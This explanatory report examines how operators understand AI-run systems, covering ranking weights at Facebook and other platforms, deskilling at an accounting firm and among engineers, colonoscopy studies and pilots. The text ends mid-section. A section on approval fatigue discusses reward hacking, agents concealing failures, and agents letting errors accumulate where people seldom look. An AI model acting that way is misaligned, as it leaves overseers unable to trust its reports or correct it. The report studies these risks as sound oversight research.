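# Human understanding of AI-operated systems: mental models, inspectable logic and deskilling

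## What do people need to understand about a system that an AI runs?

An AI-operated system is a platform or service in which an AI makes and carries out routine decisions while people supervise. Such systems now rank posts and products, set prices, draw up schedules, repair faults and write code. A system's operators are the people responsible for how it runs, whether they are engineers, controllers, clinicians or accountants. They set its goals, approve changes to it, and have to take over when the AI fails or meets a case it cannot handle. Taking over requires knowledge that operators seldom need while the system runs well.

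A lever is any setting that an operator or the AI can change to alter the system's behaviour, such as a weight, a threshold or a limit. A lever's tradeoff is what gets worse when someone moves it to improve something else. Two other terms come from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict it and decide what to do. Researchers can test a mental model by asking the person for predictions. Situation awareness means knowing the system's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. A driver who has looked at a phone for ten seconds still has a good mental model of the car but has lost most of their situation awareness.

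An operator may understand any of four things about an AI-run system without understanding the others. The first is the work itself, meaning what a competent person would do if the AI were absent. For a news feed, that is judging whether a post is worth a reader's time. The second is how the AI decides, from the data it takes in to the calculation it performs. The third is the system's present state, including which settings are active and whether last night's data arrived. The fourth is the effect of changing each control, including what improves and what gets worse.

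Someone can know a system's subject matter and its logic thoroughly and still be wrong about what it is doing at a given moment. At the Chinese internet company Tencent, a business team without engineers adjusts the weights that help decide which offers appear after a customer pays. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes how an AI agent compared those settings with the scores on the live page. One item's working weight was 67 times lower than the figure in the configuration table, because a separate quota system altered weights before they took effect. Someone on the team could have missed this even with a thorough knowledge of the offers and the ranking formula.

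### A feed with three weights

Suppose a social media feed puts posts in order by this score:

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(comment) − 20 × P(report)

Each P is a model's estimate of the probability that a particular user will like, comment on or report the post if it appears. The numbers in front are the weights, and adjusting any of them can change the ranking. Two posts are candidates for the top place.

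| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(report) | Score with comment weight 5 | Score with comment weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.29 |

With the original weights, A scores well above B. A manager who wants livelier conversation then triples the comment weight, and B overtakes A. For every thousand times the feed shows B instead of A, it gets 20 more comments, 60 fewer likes, and 10 reports instead of one. The penalty for reports hasn't changed, but it now counts for little beside the larger comment term.

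The lever also changes the order in jumps. The two scores tie at a comment weight of 12, so a cautious manager who raised it from 5 to 11 would see no change in the order of these posts and might conclude that the setting was harmless. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the shopping platform Shopee, compares the scores to a point moving inside a room, with the order changing only when the point passes through a wall into the next room. The positions of the walls depend on the other levers. To keep the comment weight at 15 and still have A on top, the manager would have to raise the report penalty from 20 to about 27.

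Real feeds have the same basic structure. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray describe a pipeline that removes forbidden material, narrows what remains to perhaps 500 candidates, scores those, and then reshuffles the list for variety. The score is mostly a weighted sum of predicted reactions, with extra terms for things like suspected low-quality news. Some weights are negative, and some differ from user to user. Staff revisit the weights when the product changes. For example, a bigger "like" button attracts more casual likes, which makes each one a weaker sign of value. On some platforms, an algorithm picks the weights to maximise a single overriding measure, such as how many users come back.

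People who know these systems well disagree about how understandable they are. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, social media algorithms are simple to understand. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom work on Instagram's policies, write in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that the outputs are "not always predictable, even to the developers". The two views are compatible, because the rule an AI follows can be simple even when the effects of adjusting it are hard to predict. In a simulation in the Knight essay, lowering users' chance of seeing a post by 10 per cent hardly affects its reach, while lowering it by 20 per cent cuts the reach tenfold. These effects depend on thousands of people passing posts on to one another, so they can't be worked out just by reading the formula.

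### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook changed settings of this kind in early 2018. Users had been liking, commenting and resharing less, so the company introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and adjusted the News Feed to increase it. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business article based on leaked documents, gives the points at launch. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, an RSVP to an event 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), puts the RSVP at 30.) Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for closeness, 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Likes, comments and shares had all counted before, a spokeswoman told Metz, but the change affected how much each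 one counted and made that depend on the relationship between the users.

A comment counted as significant mainly because of its length, and about five different words were enough. An insult could therefore earn the same 30 points as a kind comment. Even between strangers, a significant comment earned 9 points, while a like earned 1 before any multiplier.

Staff had little over a month to settle these numbers. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and tested three strengths of the new scale on a subset of users. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the surveys apparently included no questions about the content of the posts and comments. This matters because the metric could not distinguish a good conversation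 from a quarrel.

The company expected the feed to be "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook and get more out of it. Some of these hopes came true, as comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. The two newspaper accounts conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell as predicted, but according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, people spent more time looking at the feed.

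Other results surprised the staff. By April 2018 the company had found that its reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had picked 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and more video. That summer, many users said in Facebook's surveys that their feeds had got worse. In November an internal analysis found that links to the publisher BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Data scientists blamed the heavy weight given to reshared material, especially a term called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if the model predicted comments and shares further along the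 chain of resharing. Facebook removed the term for civic and health content in spring 2020. By that September it had also cut the weight of the angry emoji to 1.5 points and planned to cut it to zero.

Some of this evidence is weak because parties and publishers had an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own conduct. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to employees, defended the change as the product of research and denied that ranking on one platform could explain a divided society. That denial may well be right, but it answers a much broader charge than the finding that staff changed ranking settings for one purpose and then discovered tradeoffs they had not foreseen. That finding rests on the company's own internal notes. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand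 how the change might backfire. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list a leaked document in which an employee laments the loss of an internal tool that had helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did.

Facebook staff planned to measure the effects of individual ranking changes. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, proposes testing three of them separately for a month in countries at risk of violence, with a control group. One change slowed posts that were spreading fast, another demoted posts that had already passed through several hands, and the third removed the downstream term altogether. The team would track inflammatory content and misinformation alongside growth, so that it could see the benefits and tradeoffs together. Such knowledge did not determine what the company should do.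 By 2020 the company understood the tradeoff and chose to prioritize MSI. When the integrity team proposed a broader removal of the downstream term that year, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a colleague's memo, would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI.

### When the AI moves the levers

People chose Facebook's weights in 2018. Because they knew which numbers they had changed and when, they knew where to start looking when complaints came in.

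Suppose an AI sets the weights used to rank posts A and B, while the operators watch a dashboard of totals. One morning comments are up, likes are down and reports have risen sharply. The AI may have tripled the comment weight. But leaving that weight at 5 and cutting the report penalty from 20 to 4 would also have put B narrowly ahead of A, with exactly the same totals for this pair. A retrained prediction model or angrier users that week could also have caused the change. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and operators cannot tell from the totals which one is at work.

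Cheng and colleagues describe a system that Shopee built, in which an automated search tries 5,000 combinations of seven ranking weights and publishes the best one about every four hours. A large language model doesn't choose the weights, but it adjusts how much the search relies on its own forecasts and how heavily it penalises combinations that break a limit. An operator who wants to know why a weight changed therefore has to examine both the search and the model's adjustments to it. During one 25-hour run, a weight governing advertised products moved between 1.96 and 8.91. The value of goods sold went from 3.6 per cent below the control group to 9.2 per cent above it, while a composite measure of advertisers' returns went from 7.9 per cent above to 8.9 per cent below.

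The final sales figure deserves little confidence because it comes from a quiet early-morning window with about 12,000 impressions, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The loss to advertisers is better supported because it appeared in each of the last five rounds. People at Shopee set the objectives and limits, and in a second country they decided which weights to freeze, test for a week and release. The language model must give a reason for each adjustment and cite past rounds as evidence. People can use this record to help reconstruct a decision, but the loop continues whether or not anyone reads it. Human work on each round has dropped from an hour or two to almost none.

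*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper use of AI at YouTube, where agents built on Google's Gemini models rewrite parts of the ranking model, including its reward function, the formula that defines a good outcome during training. Engineers supply the initial research idea and, at the end, review the metrics from live experiments. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64 per cent of the previous six months' manual launches on a site-wide measure. It also took them two weeks to tune four reward settings that engineers had tried to tune by hand for several months without success. The agents attach a short explanation to each proposal, but an engineer who sees only the initial idea and the final metrics learns that a change worked without learning what it traded away.

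Other companies divide the work in similar ways. In *MLE Agents* (2026), agents write, train and evaluate changes to large search rankers, while engineers control the objective, the direction of the search and the final review. Most such agents work on the model or on offline development, but the agent in *CORAL* (2026) intervenes continually in a live recommender and adapts to the measured results, which leaves less time between a change and its effect on users.

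Tencent's payment page shows that AI can also help while a person makes the decisions. The business team there made about 920 weight changes in 30 days. Before a change, an operator can ask in plain language what would happen if an item's weight went from 0.45 to 0.80. The agent replays that day's traffic and returns the expected change in revenue and the items that would gain or lose their places, typically in about three seconds, so the operator sees the tradeoff before deciding. Ao and colleagues report gains in revenue and speed, but these gains don't show whether operators get better at predicting the answer before they ask.

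### Four ways of falling short

When an operator misses a fault in an AI-run system, the cause may be a lapse of attention or judgement, or a lack of knowledge.

Complacency means checking a system less because it has been reliable. The feed's operator could have spotted the rise in reports, but had stopped opening that page of the dashboard months earlier, after it had been empty for many mornings in a row.

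Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator with this bias sees the number of reports rising but still approves the AI's new weights, assuming the AI has taken the reports into account.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill or understanding through disuse. An engineer who set the comment weight by hand for years could guess roughly what a change would do. After an AI has set the weight for long enough, the engineer's guesses are no longer any good.

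Failed skill formation happens when automation prevents someone from acquiring a skill at all. An engineer hired after an AI took over the system, for example, never had the judgement that an older colleague has lost. A refresher course might restore the colleague's judgement, but the new engineer would need the same years of practice that built it, or some substitute for them.

"Deskilling" also has an older, more political meaning. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman described it as a deliberate management strategy. Employers separate the planning of work from its execution, so that each job needs less skill and costs less, and managers gain control over the work. Skills can also be lost through disuse without any such intention, even in a company that values its engineers' judgement highly but has stopped giving them occasions to use it.

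## How do staff come to depend on the system?

Companies usually automate the work that comes up often and is easy to specify. People do the rest and must step in when the automation fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement leaves people least prepared for the work they still have to do.

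Her argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. They also have to watch the automation and take over if it goes wrong. They usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, so doing it well demands more skill than running the plant by hand on an ordinary day.

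Operators lose skill when a machine runs the plant for them. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and sends the output swinging around the target. After years of watching a machine do this, an experienced operator may be a novice again. When the output swings, that person can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own corrections are to blame. Operators also forget how the plant works, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom lessons don't replace this knowledge, since operators learn how a process behaves by trying something and seeing what happens.

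Watching the automation gives staff little practice. Even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour in front of a display on which almost nothing happens. A manager can make them keep a log, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". They also can't check each decision of a computer that works faster and takes more factors into account than they do, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

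When Bainbridge wrote, former manual operators supervised the automated plants. She reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A company can easily misjudge why its supervision works. It works well for the first ten years because the supervisors used to do the job, but the new arrangement doesn't give their successors that experience.

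Bainbridge supported her argument with a handful of studies and some anecdotes. In one anecdote, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the plant to manual. She took this as a sign of how much operators value knowing that they could take over.

### Seven years of automated accounting

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how much of what Bainbridge feared happened at an accounting firm in northern Europe. The firm, given the pseudonym AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom 13 worked at the firm, two worked for a software supplier and one was a director of the national association of accounting firms. The researchers were asking about automation in general when they learned by chance that experienced accountants were struggling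 with a task they used to complete at the push of a button.

The task was fixed-asset accounting, which means tracking the buildings, machines and vehicles a company owns and spreading their cost over the years they are used. In AccComp's country, the yearly cost in a company's accounts can differ from the one on its tax return. If the accounts show a cost of €10,000 for a machine this year and the tax return shows €15,000, someone has to record the €5,000 difference. Differences that build up for several years without adjustment are hard to trace to their source.

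Until 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered the purchase prices and chose a method of depreciation, and the program calculated everything else and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It could display the logic behind its calculations and suggest answers to questions from the tax office. The supplier updated it whenever the law changed. AccComp appointed one accountant as "key user", who went to outside training sessions and taught the others.

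The program did its job well, and queries from the tax office, once frequent, nearly stopped. Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Her colleague Amy often stopped listening during internal training because the program already handled whatever the trainer was explaining. Another accountant, Mary, pasted the program's suggested replies into her answers to the tax office.

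In 2015 AccComp's managers decided to run all accounting on one system and withdrew the program. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the firm's balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, which the old program had done automatically. Amy said the accountants "kind of didn't even know" about this step. AccComp had to call in the supplier's consultants to reconstruct the figures, and one accountant believed the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

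Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a pattern from systems theory known as "shifting the burden". A person who is always tired can sleep better or drink coffee. Coffee works at once, which makes it easier to put off the sleep, which makes the next coffee more necessary. The accountants' burden was a slow and intricate task. They could lighten it gradually by getting better at it, or immediately by giving it to the software. A firm can do both, but at AccComp the quick remedy weakened the slow one through two loops:

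- Among the accountants, reliance on the program led to complacency, then to less attention to the work, then to less skill. The task became harder for them to do unaided, which increased their reliance.
- Among the managers, reliance brought better results and therefore complacency. They did little to enforce the upkeep of skills, so the accountants paid still less attention.

"Attention to the work" here means three habits, all of which the accountants lost. They stopped following the steps in the task, so they did not know that someone had to record the yearly differences. They stopped keeping up with tax law, which changes every year. They also stopped assessing the program's outputs and sent its reports to the tax office without examining them further, even though they were legally responsible for them. The program's display of its own logic could have helped them follow the task, but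 they rarely opened it. The researchers think the display may even have encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could find an explanation there if they needed one.

The firm saw only good signs. Errors fell, the work took less time, and the reports were correct whether or not the accountants understood them. The firm could have discovered the loss of skill only by asking the accountants to do the task without the program, but nobody assessed their skills. Outside training was optional. The accountants also knew where to find the knowledge, which can feel much like having it. Carol, who ran the department and was highly proficient in fixed assets, found out only after the change. When she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

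The program affected the accountants differently. Sue had known the work well before it arrived. Amy and Mary joined around the time it was introduced, and although they could handle standard cases, they never learned the finer points. In this report's terms, Sue's case was deskilling and theirs was largely failed skill formation, and neither was visible in the firm's results.

The accountants recovered their skills by doing the work themselves. They opened old client files to see what the program had done, exported its spreadsheets to try to work out its method, read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. The managers arranged workshops on example cases and sent people to outside courses, this time with compulsory attendance. The accountants had begged for the automation to return, but the managers thought people should have this knowledge. By mid-2017 skills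 were clearly improving. AccComp then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but expected each team to keep the know-how among its members.

The case has limits. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, and the account of the seven years relies on what interviewees remembered afterwards. Nobody tested their skills before, during or after that period, so the case can't show how much they lost or when. The loops are an interpretation of the interviews, adapted from an existing template. Practising accountants who reviewed the model found it recognisable, which supports it somewhat but doesn't test it. The case also came to light because something went wrong. Firms where staff relied just as heavily on a program but kept their skills, or never needed them again, would not have drawn the same attention.

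The program had worked for seven years, and the trouble came when managers removed it without knowing what it did. One could blame the managers rather than reliance on the program, but their ignorance was part of the same process, since nobody left at the firm could easily have told them everything the program was doing.

### Routine faults as practice

AI products have begun to do for software engineers what the program did for AccComp's accountants. During an incident, such as a website slowing down or a server failing, an AI tool can now read the alerts, form hypotheses, check them against measurements from the system and look for recent changes to the code. It can also apply a repair, so no engineer has to wake up for a routine fault at night.

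Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that these routine faults also gave engineers a safe way to learn how their systems fail. An engineer who traces a slow page to an overloaded database also learns which other services depend on it. That knowledge may be useless until three of those services fail together. Kalache, who used to help keep LinkedIn's systems running, predicts that the average time to repair a fault will fall while the time to repair complex ones will rise sharply.

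A team could easily miss such a change. Suppose it handles 100 incidents a month: 95 routine ones that take 30 minutes each and five hard ones that take four hours each. The average repair time is about 40 minutes. An AI tool then cuts the routine repairs to five minutes, but the engineers, out of practice, need eight hours for each hard one. The average drops to 29 minutes. A manager who tracks the average sees an improvement of more than a quarter, even though the five hard failures now last twice as long for customers. The average would reassure this manager much as correct tax reports reassured the managers at AccComp.

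Kalache gives no data for the prediction and works for Rootly, which sells incident-response tools and has helped develop training simulations for engineers. The mechanism is plausible and close to the one Bainbridge described, but a team would need to record hard incidents separately for some time to know whether it was happening.

### Engineers whose code an AI writes

More evidence is available on programmers, some of it from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the programming agent Claude Code. The company studied its own staff in August 2025. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) draws on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 Claude Code transcripts.

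The respondents used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work, up from the 28 per cent they recalled for a year earlier. Most still supervised it closely, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. The transcripts suggest that supervision was getting lighter. Between February and August, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of times a person intervened in a session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

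One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute. Others described what they were losing. One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". With Claude, the engineer goes straight to the fault. A senior engineer, in the same position as Bainbridge's first supervisors, felt fairly safe because years of programming "the hard way" had taught them what a correct answer looks like, and said that a beginner would need deliberate effort to learn this.

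Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", since people need coding skills to supervise Claude and may lose those skills by using it. Some staff disagreed that this was a problem. One said AI had sped up their learning in some areas. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". The accountants at AccComp did regain their skills, but it took many months and the firm needed outside help in the meantime. A third engineer rejected the idea of getting rusty, saying programming would never return to its earlier form. That may be true of writing code, but it leaves open how much an engineer must know to judge code written by an AI.

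These are the opinions of people who work for the company that sells the product. They answered under their own names, and those with strong views were probably more likely to take part. The study therefore documents a change in how they work and their worry about it, but it did not measure whether they lost skill.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. LeMagIT's article on the company's stock-market filing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), reported that Claude's share of the code had reached 90 per cent by October.

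In one episode from Anthropic's account, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days. Saving that time was plainly worthwhile during a live failure, but an engineer who spent those days on the problem would have learned how the training system fits together. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and said they realised at those moments that they had lost track of their own work.

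Code review is changing in the same way. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated Claude reviewer already examines proposed changes. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, so it can find bugs that good engineers miss. But engineers keep up with a system partly by reading their colleagues' code, and they have less reason to read it carefully if a reliable reviewer has already checked it.

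In September 2026 Anthropic proposed public measures of how far AI is taking over AI development, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, gives the results. Claude "led" about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The ratings came from Claude, which studied how staff carried out a sample of tasks and then, as a separate judge, graded how automated the tasks were.

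According to the same report, automated monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. No one could read all 100,000, so some filter is unavoidable, but it means the reviewers depend on the monitors for what they see. Bainbridge asked who would notice when an industrial alarm system was not working, and the same question applies to these monitors.

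Some evidence suggests that expertise still helps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it. When the person knew the subject well, sessions succeeded more often and Claude did more work per instruction. But on coding tasks, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. Knowledge of the work itself seems to have kept more of its value than knowledge of programming, at least while Claude is available. Success in an ordinary session, where the code passes its tests, is weak evidence of who could cope if they had to take over from the AI.

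### Approvals that nobody reads

The accountants at AccComp could stop checking, but users of many AI agents have to keep responding, because the agents ask for permission before they edit a file, run a command or send a message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users develop "approval fatigue" after enough of these requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Bainbridge's operators could similarly fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

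Approving an agent's work carefully is hard because the user has to remember its plan, understand its latest step and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, treating the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These assumptions are often right, which strengthens the habit. Someone checking the record of approvals can't tell whether the user has stopped reading or the agent has stopped making mistakes, because the user would approve nearly every step in either case.

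Mitchell and colleagues then argue that hasty approvals could make future agents harder to supervise. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge agents in use by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users object. A tired user accepts a vague but smoothly written plan that an alert user might reject. If developers count both users' approvals as evidence of good work, training will favour whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries, simplified plans and fewer interruptions. The next version of the agent is then easier to approve without thinking, so its users practise their judgement even less and their approvals become even less reliable as training feedback.

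This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval as a stand-in for correct and well-examined work. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for an AI system that earns a high score without achieving the purpose behind the score. Here the weak point in the scoring would be the tired person giving approval. In a more worrying version, an agent learns which parts of its work people seldom inspect and lets its failures accumulate there. In this proposal, the people and the software would change in response to each other, whereas at AccComp the accountants' habits changed but the software did not.

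The loop is so far a proposal. Mitchell and colleagues label their diagram of it "potential", and their position paper draws on other people's studies. Several of the links have some support on their own. For example, users prefer models that flatter them, and agents sometimes conceal failures. But the paper presents no deployed agent that became easier to approve without careful checking because its developer trained it on careless approvals. The loop also requires developers to train on those approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards training on feedback from other AI models, which would weaken this route but also reduce the influence of human correction.

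They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but their supporting evidence is mainly users' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which shows what happens to a supervisor over several years. They also suggest looking for the feedback loop directly by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident and easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue.

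## Do experienced staff lose skills they once had?

The accountants at AccComp and the engineers at Anthropic said they had lost skills, but nobody tested them. A proper test would compare how well experienced people do a task unaided before and after a period of using automation. Few workplaces allow this comparison, but it is possible in colonoscopy because doctors carry out thousands of similar examinations and record what they find in each.

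### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if not removed. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. It doesn't measure how many adenomas they missed, because the total is unknown, but higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

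AI detection software marks suspected polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such software at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before installation with those from the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after installation, to allow for doctors getting used to the software.

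The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the AI was installed, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4 per cent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference to the estimate.

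However, the centres also became busier that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left them free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were busier and more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. For more than a third of them, the records did not include the reason for the examination.

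The records also lacked withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. This is probably the study's most serious gap, because a doctor who hurried would find less even without losing any skill.

In the months after installation, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. But detection could also have fallen without any loss of skill. If the winter's patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were rushing, detection would have fallen on days with and without AI, and the software would have offset part of the fall.

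The fall was also uneven. The rate among the five women dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate among the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

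*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of evidence on AI and human judgement, also objects that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the results, because neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first half of this objection is weak. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas did stay level, at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

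### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that people with decades of experience could lose an ability in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That sounds more like complacency than deskilling, and a reminder to search carefully may be enough to correct it, whereas a doctor who can no longer recognise a flat, pale adenoma needs practice.

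In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps might spend more effort on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. The Polish records can't confirm this reading because they don't show where the doctors focused.

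In their reply, printed beside the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori conceded that the study was a way of generating hypotheses and called for trials to find out "whether this effect is genuine".

### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of its examination rooms had the software, so its doctors, like those in Poland, kept switching between aided and unaided work. The study compared 2,356 examinations of each kind, matched for patient characteristics. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. Three more years of practice might have improved their detection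 anyway, which could hide a small harmful effect of the software. Okumura's group wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026) that studies of deskilling so far differ too much in length, doctors and methods to allow a firm conclusion.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at three Norwegian clinics that came closer to the ideal test. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't need laboratory analysis. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the software, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. Three of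 the six had a higher detection rate at the end than at the start, and the other three had a lower one.

The margin of error on the final rate runs from roughly 23 to 31 per cent, so a fall as steep as the one in Poland is unlikely for these six doctors, but the trial can't rule out a smaller one.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the decline is real but fades after doctors give up the software. The Japanese study counts against this explanation, because its doctors were also still using the software and showed no decline. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, and so had no reason to lose skill. Their detection rate did not improve while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues think some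 of them may have disliked it or rarely used it.

The Polish result is a warning, but later work has not confirmed it. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours each on average, nearly three quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along its route. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out instructions but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

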